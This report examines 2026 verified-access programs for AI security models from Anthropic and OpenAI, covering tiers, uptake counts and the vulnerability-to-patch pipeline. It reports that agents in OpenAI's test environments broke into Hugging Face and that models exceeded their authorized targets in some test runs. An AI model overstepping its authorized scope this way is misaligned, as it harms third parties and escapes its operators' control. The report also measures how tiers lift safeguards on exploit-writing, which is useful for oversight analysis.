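# Public evidence on the uptake and results of verified access to AI security models

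## What is verified security access, and what would count as evidence that it works?

Verified access lets approved users do security work that an AI developer's models block for everyone else. The developer checks who the user is and what the work is for, then gives approved users a restricted model. This may be more capable than any public model, or it may be a familiar model that refuses less. Two American companies run the main programs, both of which began in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with Project Glasswing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began with Trusted Access for Cyber and now runs its program under the name Daybreak. Both companies justify the programs as giving defenders a head start over attackers. Much of the difficulty in finding out whether defenders have gained one is deciding what to count.

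### Why the same skill serves both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers never intended, such as reading another customer's messages or taking over the machine. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. To find a vulnerability, a model reads the program, looks for places where a check may be missing, and tests them by trying to break something. These steps are the same whether a defender or an attacker makes the request. A defender often needs a working exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, and an attacker builds the same exploit to use against a victim.

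The request itself therefore reveals little about the user's intent. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or a thief who has stolen it. An AI developer that blocks such requests also blocks the programmer. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Checking the user's passport and employer may distinguish the programmer from the thief when the wording of the request cannot.

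OpenAI showed the effect of verified access with two requests in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The first asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The public model refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit. The second request asked for that exploit to be run against a live address. The trusted-access model refused this too, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the most permissive version, complied.

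OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured how much each level of access unlocks. OpenAI tested advanced requests, such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the public GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model at the first level of verified access completed 2.0%, and the specialized GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten multistage attack exercises, with five attempts at each exercise per access level. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards stopped all 50 public attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest approved tier, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts, and the other four succeeded. At the next tier up, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50.

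The developers ran these tests themselves and used offensive tasks, so the results do not measure how often an analyst studying malware gets interrupted. They do show that "has verified access" can mean very different levels of access, so a headcount that mixes the tiers is a poor guide to how many people can build exploits.

Users without verified access can still do some security work with public models. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic describes its public safeguards as blocking "most cyber work". But Help Net Security reports that the company also told customers they can still use public models to review code, patch known issues and find vulnerabilities in source code they own. Any benefit credited to verified access has to go beyond what public models already provide.

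### The programs, February to November 2026

OpenAI moved first, opening Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February alongside its coding model GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce the automated blocks, and teams wanting something more permissive could ask to join an invitation-only program. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, a blog note on OpenAI's later post of the same name, wrote that individuals verify their identity with a photograph of a government identity document, which an outside company, Persona, processes.

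That later post, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026), added further tiers. The top tier offered GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 that refuses less and can analyze compiled programs without their source code. On 7 May, OpenAI released a preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. It said it had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not mean it to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5.

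Daybreak also launched in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI gave it two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers the general models without their system-level security filters, for work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers specially trained security models for vulnerability research, exploit validation and authorized attacks on a client's systems.

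OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber on 5 November, at first to selected Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model to stay inside the targets that a researcher has authorized. The company had reason to, because in July agents in its own test environments had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a test that surrounds the assigned task with easy but forbidden targets, GPT‑6 Cyber went beyond its authorized targets in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, against 5.51% for its predecessor. Checking the user's identity does not prevent this kind of harm, because an honest user can still set off an attack on the wrong machine.

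On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld this model from the public because, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. That spring, Anthropic also began the Cyber Verification Program, which let vetted professionals use its ordinary Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Results from one program can't simply be applied to the other, because Glasswing participants had a stronger model, while Cyber Verification Program participants mostly had fewer interruptions.

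In June, Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organizations to Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October, the company merged the two programs into one with three tiers. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and vulnerability validation, and is open to individuals as well as organizations. Red Team Access adds authorized attack simulations. Specialized Access is for organizations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government vet these organizations together, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

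Checks are stricter for higher tiers. Anthropic asks individuals for an identity document and sometimes a live selfie, according to its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs professional standing in its own name, such as an accreditation or public credit for a recent discovery. The guide caps approved users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, and sets no default cap for organizations with Defense Access.

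Google has done something comparable at least once, when it gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, as Riley notes.

### The life of a vulnerability

A model's report of a possible vulnerability is called a candidate until a person has checked it. In triage, a person reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity, meaning how much damage an attacker could do and how easily. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0. The true positive rate is the share of reviewed candidates found to be real. It depends a good deal on who judges the candidates and what they accept as real.

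Next, someone has to tell the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software. Volunteers often maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By custom, the finder reports the flaw privately and holds back the details while the maintainer works on a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic follows the common industry rule of publishing the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the patch comes sooner. For a flaw found on 1 September, the details are due on 30 November if there is no patch, or around 30 October if a patch is available on 15 September. Public records therefore lag the work by weeks or months, so a thin record early in a program is weak evidence of failure.

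Three kinds of record matter for outsiders:

- **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An entry has an identifier such as CVE-2026-5194, in which 2026 is a year and the last number has no meaning of its own.
- **GHSA** stands for GitHub Security Advisory, a notice on the code-hosting site GitHub. One flaw may have both a GHSA and a CVE, so adding the two together counts some flaws twice.
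- **A KEV list** records known exploited vulnerabilities, those that attackers have used in real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one and the company VulnCheck another. Both depend on somebody noticing the attack.

### From approval to a prevented attack

Several steps separate a developer's decision to admit a user from a prevented attack, and a program can do well at one step and badly at the next. Most published figures describe only one of these steps.

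| Link | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The developer has accepted the user and the purpose | Whether anyone has used the access |
| Active | Someone is using the restricted model | Whether the work produces anything |
| Candidate | The model has reported a possible flaw | Whether the flaw exists |
| Confirmed | A reviewer has judged the flaw real | Whether a public model or an older tool would have found it |
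| Reported | The maintainer has the details | Whether the maintainer has time to act |
| Patched | A fix exists | Who is running it |
| Patch installed | Particular systems no longer have the flaw | Whether anyone would have attacked them through it |
| Attack prevented | Harm that would have occurred did not | How large the harm would have been, and what preventing it cost |

The number of approved customers is a poor guide to how many people actively use the access. Anthropic warns that on most products, an administrator must assign the access to particular roles or workspaces after approval before anyone can use it. On Team plans, approval switches on access for every user, including any who do no security work. Counts of approved or active users also leave out some beneficiaries. Since 21 August, business customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product, have been able to run scans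 with the restricted model Claude Mythos 5. They receive findings and suggested patches but cannot prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains this arrangement as a way to spread the benefit at lower risk.

Confirming a candidate flaw means judging both whether it is real and how severe it is. In Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, reviewers had by May accepted about nine in ten of the serious candidates they examined as real, but only about six in ten as high or critical. The steps also don't always happen in order, and some are skipped. Some maintainers asked for reports without prior triage, so Anthropic sent them unconfirmed candidates. A company that scans its own code reports to nobody outside. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so outsiders have no CVE or GHSA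 to count.

How impressive a figure should seem depends on which stage of the defensive process it measures. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the program's main page, reports that its open-source work has identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. The first number is about four times the last, though both describe the same effort. OpenAI's outline of the process also includes deploying and verifying a patch, but these counts end at acceptance.

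Unlike the others, the last link has to be estimated, because nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. The estimate needs a baseline of what would have been found, fixed or attacked without the access. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw, the maintainer patches it and every user installs the patch. If a public model would have found the same flaw a week later, the access brought the fix forward by a week. That week may have mattered a great deal if an attacker was about to find the flaw.

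Even a seemingly direct case needs this comparison. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer. Stopping the transfer did not require patching a software flaw, so the case skips most of the chain's earlier steps. But Anthropic does not say whether the bank's other controls would have caught the transfer anyway.

Net defensive benefit is the harm that the access prevents minus the harm and burden it causes, including misuse, accidents like the one at Hugging Face and the hours maintainers spend on reports. Even a large number of findings cannot establish a net benefit. Anthropic seems to accept this. When it announced a new security effort on 8 October, the company wrote that Glasswing partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

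### One flaw on the chain: wolfSSL

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, a component that other programs use to secure their connections. According to Anthropic, billions of devices use it and it has a reputation for security. When a device connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed statement of its identity, and a library of this sort checks the signature. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates. The attacker could then put up a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to the visitor. The flaw is CVE-2026-5194.

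Anthropic found the flaw by scanning open-source code with its own model, so no outside defender had to apply for access or switch it on. The case shows what the model can do, but it isn't evidence for the first two links of verified access in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't show what an approved organization does with the model.

The evidence for the middle of the chain is much stronger. The candidate came with a working exploit, which is about the strongest confirmation possible. Under Anthropic's usual procedure, the company or an outside security firm also reproduces the problem before anyone contacts the maintainer, though Anthropic does not say in its account who did so here. By 22 May, Anthropic was calling the flaw "now-patched" and promising a full technical analysis within weeks. A patch is good evidence that the maintainers took the report seriously.

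Anthropic's account gives no figure for how many devices run the corrected version of wolfSSL. This matters more than usual because wolfSSL is a library, so the fix does not reach users directly. A manufacturer that built wolfSSL into a router has to produce new software for the router, and then the router's owner has to install it. A count of devices running the corrected version, even for a few large manufacturers, would help show how far the fix has reached.

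The final link would still need a baseline. wolfSSL's reputation for security suggests that capable people had examined it and missed the flaw, but doesn't show whether a public model would have missed it too. A KEV entry would show that attackers had used the flaw, which would make the patch look more valuable to everyone who had installed it in time. The lack of an entry would be harder to interpret, because the patch may have arrived before attackers did, or attackers might never have found the flaw even without the patch.

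## How many organizations have access, and how many use it?

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in Daybreak, the largest public count of verified access. Anthropic has announced about 200 partners for Project Glasswing but apparently hasn't published a number for its Cyber Verification Program. Neither company appears to have published a count of active users, so it is much harder to find out how many of them use the access regularly.

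### The published counts

About 50 partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and on 2 June Anthropic offered it to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total with access at about 200, which was a little premature because each new organization still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic does not seem to have announced how many of the 150 met those requirements.

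OpenAI's first figures for Trusted Access for Cyber were a goal. On 14 April, it wrote that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) pointed out that they would get access only if they completed the verification checks. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 businesses that had signed up. In June, according to ITPro, more than 30 open-source projects had committed to Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security firm Trail of Bits to help such projects fix their flaws.

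The figure of 2,000 comes from OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Two months later, on the day GPT‑6 Cyber launched, the company put the number of professionals only in the "thousands", according to Fernholz's TechCrunch article *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*

| Date (2026) | Program | Count and unit | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Project Glasswing | About 50 partners | Had access | Anthropic |
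| 14 April | Trusted Access for Cyber | "Thousands" of individuals, "hundreds" of teams | Target | OpenAI |
| 16 April | Trusted Access for Cyber | 17 named companies | Had signed up | OpenAI |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing | About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries | Selected, with security requirements still to meet | Anthropic |
| June | Patch the Planet | More than 30 open-source projects | Had committed to take part | ITPro |
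| 3 September | Daybreak | "Thousands" of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces | Already using it, according to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Cyber Verification Program | No count in the guide for applicants | Open to applications | Anthropic |
| 5 November | Daybreak | "Thousands" of professionals | Taking part | Fernholz |

The OpenAI rows don't establish growth between April and September, because the April figure of hundreds of teams was a target and the September figure of 2,000 counted organizations, not teams. The November figure is too vague to show whether the program had grown since September.

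### Why the counts cannot be added

A workspace is a separate area inside a customer's account, with its own members and settings. OpenAI does not explain whether a bank with three workspaces would count once, three times or four times among the 2,000. One company can also have several approvals from Anthropic, which treats a firm's Claude account and its Claude Console account, used by developers, as separate organizations that must each apply.

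The September figures also imply surprisingly few people per customer. "Thousands" of defenders usually means between 2,000 and 10,000, which would be an average of one to five for each approved organization or workspace. OpenAI's examples of users include cybersecurity companies and law enforcement agencies, many of which must employ more than five people in security. Many of the 2,000 may be one-person workspaces, or large organizations may have given access to only a few of their staff.

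Some organizations are in both companies' programs. CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks are all on OpenAI's list of 17. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* names CrowdStrike and NVIDIA among the first Glasswing partners, and SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* names Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks as partners. The SC Media article also relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA had joined Glasswing. OpenAI lists both among the organizations it supplies. Adding Glasswing's 200 to Daybreak's 2,000 would count all of these at least twice. Adding any future total for the Cyber Verification Program could also double-count organizations, because Glasswing members now belong to that program's top tier.

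The Daybreak counts also combine the Blue and Red tiers, and OpenAI has not published how its thousands of users divide between them. When OpenAI ran its models on RemoteExploitBench, a test of exploits against remote machines, GPT‑6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and GPT‑6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

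The counts exclude the customers of approved vendors, just as they exclude the users of Claude Security. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI began letting participating security vendors build GPT‑5.5 with trusted access into their products and services. By September, partners had announced more than 35 such products and services. Anthropic also lets approved firms do security work for clients, but the firms need a separate approval, and the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. One approved vendor might therefore protect anywhere from zero to thousands of customers.

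### Signs of actual use

Anthropic probably has much of the information needed to count active customers. Its Console shows each administrator how many of the customer's workspaces are active, for example "1 of 2 workspaces active". A workspace stays inactive until it meets the program's security requirements. If a customer exceeds the user limit for one of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. A total of active workspaces across all customers would help considerably to distinguish approval from use, but Anthropic does not appear to have released one.

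Anthropic wrote in June that each of the first Glasswing partners had begun using Mythos Preview "at large scale" within the first weeks. It gave no figures for hours, users or amounts of code, but it could probably tell, because there were only about 50 partners and some were in close contact with its staff.

The evidence for the larger group is thinner. Anthropic's October results for Glasswing came from a survey of some partners that produced 33 reports, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). If each report came from a different partner, about one in six of the 200 contributed. The others may still have used the model heavily and preferred to keep their flaws private. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times the reported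 total. An estimate that large seems to depend on many of the partners that did not contribute also being active, which a count of active users would test.

The most specific usage figure is for NATO. OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion "raw input and output tokens" a month in its work with the company, which supplies cybersecurity models to NATO's core institutions through the alliance's Communications and Information Agency. Tokens are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model reads (input) or writes (output).

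This number is easy to misread, because a model working as an agent, taking many steps on its own, often rereads the earlier material at every step. In a hypothetical job of 200 steps, an agent carrying 100,000 tokens of code and notes would read 20 million tokens. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would cover 15,000 jobs a month, or about 500 a day, though real jobs vary enormously in size. The word "raw" suggests that OpenAI counted the reread text in full, and "up to" suggests that the figure comes from the busiest month.

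The 300 billion tokens are strong evidence that NATO is doing more than trying the tools out. The total doesn't show how many analysts were involved, since a few people can start hundreds of automated scans. It also doesn't measure results, because a model that keeps repeating the same steps uses more tokens than one that finds the flaw at once.

OpenAI says it has provided its cyber models to ENISA and to agencies in France, Germany and Poland. ENISA and the Polish response team CERT Polska have used them, since both have reported flaws found with the models' help. OpenAI says only that the French and German agencies have access. On 23 September, OpenAI said it would offer Daybreak to Ukraine's government, and it has since said the country's digital ministry is using it. OpenAI also said the companies Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Calif and Cisco were already working with GPT‑6 Cyber when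 it launched.

### The $1 billion commitment

On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized Daybreak access, training and technical support for organizations with few security resources. Priority goes to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The offer began in the United States, with partner countries to follow. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credit is valued at OpenAI's prices, so the company's own cost is presumably lower.

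OpenAI wants recipients to use the credit within six months, by early March 2027, which would average about $167 million a month. Max Justicz, a startup's technology chief who looks for security flaws as a hobby, told Fernholz that he had spent about $5,000 to find several exploits. OpenAI's own search for flaws in Linux cost $1.2 million. A billion dollars would cover about 200,000 efforts like Justicz's or more than 800 like the Linux search.

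Utilities and town governments will probably struggle to use that much, since a lack of staff is one of the reasons they qualify. Someone has to choose the systems to examine, check the results and install the fixes without interrupting the water supply. In a much smaller scheme, after attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams found and fixed problems while the systems kept running, but it does not say how many utilities took part.

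For now, the $1 billion shows how much access OpenAI is willing to supply. The amount recipients have spent by March, broken down by type of organization, would be much better evidence of uptake. The scheme could also be the basis for a controlled trial.

### Who is inside and who is missing

Most of the publicly named organizations are large companies. Eight of the 17 on OpenAI's April list are big banks or asset managers, such as JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock, and most of the others sell security, cloud or computing products. The list includes no utilities, hospitals, schools or community banks. Glasswing's first partners included Apple, Amazon, Broadcom and Microsoft.

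Anthropic's June expansion brought in power, water and healthcare organizations, but the company declined to name the newcomers. Press reports based on unnamed sources have identified Okta, Samsung and the New York Stock Exchange, and CyberScoop also named the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik. These organizations may not be typical of the group, since reporters are more likely to hear and write about a famous company than a regional water supplier.

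Anthropic has a reason for favoring large organizations. It estimates that for most of the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and many of these partners maintain code that others depend on. When one of them fixes a flaw in its code, all its customers can install the fix. But a patch from a large software company won't solve a small water utility's own problems, such as a badly configured network or equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports.

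In April, OpenAI wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run these models themselves. It planned to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries, and criticized the alternative of limiting the models to a very small number of approved partners.

Volunteer maintainers have mixed access. The projects in Patch the Planet include cURL, Python and Go, which are among the best known in open-source software and not representative of the thousands of small libraries that other programs rely on. OpenAI said in April that its free security scanning had reached over 1,000 open-source projects, but receiving scans does not mean that a project's maintainers can direct a restricted model. Anthropic requires individual maintainers to have a paid account for Defense Access and does not offer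 them Red Team Access, the higher tier. Organizations that want Red Team Access must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, among other requirements. An in-house team must also prove that it has an established security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year.

In June, Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. If that means 200,000, the lowest natural reading, Glasswing's 200 partners would make up 0.1% of the total and Daybreak's 2,000 organizations and workspaces 1%. OpenAI's "thousands" of defenders would make up less than 5% even if they numbered just under 10,000. These comparisons are rough because the estimate mixes people with organizations and leaves out anyone protected indirectly,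 but they suggest that direct access is still at a very early stage.

Uptake should be easier to measure within a membership body. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) helps American public bodies such as utilities, hospitals, schools and police forces share warnings and respond to attacks. OpenAI is running a pilot with it that combines Daybreak access with training. OpenAI says MS-ISAC serves "thousands" of organizations, but Help Net Security notes that the company has not disclosed the size of the pilot's first group. With exact figures for both, anyone could track the share of organizations taking part from month to month.

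OpenAI offers a more impressive figure for utilities. Its second meeting for them, in September, drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia who together serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security responds that this measures attendance at a meeting. Some of those utilities may have gone on to use Daybreak, but the figure doesn't show how many.

### Complaints about refusals, checks and waiting

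Verified users still run into refusals. On an earlier version of its program page, Anthropic warned that approved users might face blocks on legitimate work, and that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The current applicant guide contains a similar warning about blocks. Justicz, who used Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw affecting the Ubuntu operating system, told Fernholz that OpenAI appeared to have "nerfed" the tier since then, meaning it had become worse at finding vulnerabilities. This is one user's impression rather than the result of a before-and-after test. The refusals in RemoteExploitBench confirm that Blue is restrictive for offensive tasks, but they don't show that it has become more restrictive.

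A defender whose approved model refuses a task may be worse equipped than an attacker. According to Fernholz, security professionals complain that criminals can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

There are also complaints that the checks are too weak. Justicz said that he joined Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driver's license. A license identifies the user, which should discourage some abuse, but it doesn't show what the person intends to do. OpenAI has since tightened at least its formal requirements. From 1 September, individual Daybreak accounts had to use hardware security keys, which are physical devices needed to log in, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The keys make it harder to steal an approved account, but they don't stop a dishonest person who has already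 been approved.

Stricter checks take longer. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but it says Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. Specialized Access, which requires joint government vetting, has no target response time. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Customers who want a Mythos model through a cloud provider must wait about five more business days after approval.

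Security executives disagree about how quickly the programs should grow. When Glasswing expanded in June, Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told SC Media that everyone else was "still outside the club". Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, warned that more partners would mean more damage if the controls failed. To judge between these views, outsiders would need to know how many eligible defenders are turned away and how often approved users abuse their access.

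Neither company appears to have published figures for applications, rejections or revocations. The closest thing to an application figure is the remark about high demand for Red Team Access, which could describe a hundred applicants or ten thousand. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, but there is no public count of how often it has done so. A low number of revocations would be reassuring only if the company also published how many suspicious cases it had investigated, because a company that rarely looks for misuse will rarely revoke access.

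## What does Anthropic's public record of findings and fixes show?

Anthropic publishes much more about the flaws its models find than about who uses the models. Since May 2026 it has run a public dashboard of vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. It also publishes a disclosure ledger, which lists the findings it has reported or plans to report. In the 2 November edition, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches. A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes. Its author, Patrick Garrity, wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure".

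Both figures come from Anthropic's own records. The higher one is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have patched, though VulnCheck is right that fixing has fallen far behind finding. Neither figure covers the flaws that Glasswing partners find in their own products, so the record can't show whether Glasswing as a whole has worked.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The May column below shows the totals for 22 May from the first edition of Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied the main totals to a public mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so there is an outside record of them.

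| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models produced candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Firms judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Anthropic reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Anthropic reported without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
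| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Maintainers patched | 97 | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

For some reports, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and writes the report. For the rest, Anthropic sends maintainers the model's finding without that check, so the 5,087 reports are not a subset of the 6,009 valid findings. In November, 63% of the reports were unchecked. Checked and unchecked reports together covered 680 projects.

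In May, Anthropic said it sent all its direct reports at the maintainers' request. The November edition gives such requests as only one reason for sending them. This is in tension with Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which says that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding the company reports. Anthropic's staff may have looked at some of the direct reports, but the dashboard warns that these reports may contain false positives.

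More than 4,000 valid findings have not gone out as reviewed reports. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of them, and some may not need a report because the maintainer already knows about the bug. Anthropic has neither sent for review nor reported roughly 28,000 other candidates, up from about 20,000 in May. Many of these may be false alarms or repeats. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, published on 8 October 2026, Anthropic called its human capacity to validate findings the bottleneck.

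Maintainers are also replying less often. They had acknowledged 91% of reports in May but 71% in November. Anthropic links the drop to the growing number of security reports maintainers receive.

The share of reports with a patch has doubled since May, from 6% to 12%, and it should rise further because many of the reports are recent. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found about 2,300 reported findings in the ledger. If the ledger roughly reflects when Anthropic sent its reports, Anthropic sent more than half of its November total after that. The patch count also misses some fixes, because Anthropic has to search for any that come without an advisory.

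There is no good public figure for how long a patch usually takes. In May, Anthropic gave an average of two weeks for high- and critical-severity flaws, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. That average leaves out flaws that were taking longer to patch.

The dashboard's 733 advisories also can't be used as a count of fixes. They consist of 230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs, which overlap, and some exist before a patch does. Advisories and findings don't always match one-to-one. One finding in FreeBSD, an operating system, has two CVEs, while a single GHSA covers three findings in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program.

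The November edition appears to be the latest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), published on 30 November, still used that edition's totals.

### What Anthropic counts as a true positive

The 629 patches amount to 1.7% of candidates, but that percentage is a poor measure of how well maintainers fix vulnerabilities because nobody has yet checked most of the candidates to see if they are real.

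The 94.2% true positive rate includes real bugs even if someone had already reported them or the maintainer is unlikely to fix them, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic includes these bugs because the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report.

A small test shows how much the true positive rate depends on its definition. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to open-source projects that sign up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The true positive rate would be 99% by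 the dashboard's definition, which counts duplicates, while 88% of the findings gave maintainers something new to act on.

VulnCheck finds it odd that the dashboard's rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals were accumulating. The definition partly answers this objection, because a duplicate of a real bug still counts as a true positive. But the totals are also puzzling. On 26 August, the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November, the number confirmed had risen by 1,433, which is more than the 1,368 increase in the number reviewed.

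The number of reviewed findings without a "valid" verdict fell from 432 to 367. New reviews alone can't explain the drop, because they can't reduce that number. Perhaps the firms changed their minds about some rejected findings, or the August total included reviews still in progress. Anthropic may also have removed some invalid findings from the count. It mentions none of these possibilities in its notes on the November update, so the higher rate is weak evidence that the models became more accurate.

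The totals also combine results from restricted models and other models. In May they covered only Claude Mythos Preview. By November they also covered other Mythos-class models and other Claude models, with no breakdown by model. Some of the growth since May may therefore come from the wider scope, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 629 patches resulted from a restricted model's findings.

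### How the ledger commits Anthropic to a sealed report

Each entry in the ledger starts as a hash, a string of characters that the standard formula SHA-3-512 computes from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can practically work backward from the hash to the document. Anthropic writes up a finding, publishes its hash and keeps the document private. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

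The document identifies the project, the affected version and the location of the code. It also contains a technical description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings available at the time and a hash of the demonstration exploit. Anthropic has revealed the wolfSSL flaw, for example, so a reader can check that the company did not rewrite the description or raise Claude's rating after publishing the document's hash.

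A match proves that Anthropic had this exact text when the hash first appeared in public. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, since a false report can have a hash too. It also doesn't show which model found the flaw, or whether someone else found it earlier.

Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records, and the date can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. Garrity noted that, as of September, the ledger had received only two bulk updates. To prove when Anthropic had a finding, someone would need a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

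Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, which makes it harder to hide mistakes. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash, the commitment date and a "withdrawn" label. Outsiders can count these withdrawals but can't see what was wrong with the findings. They also can't confirm from the ledger that it is complete, because Anthropic chooses which findings to enter.

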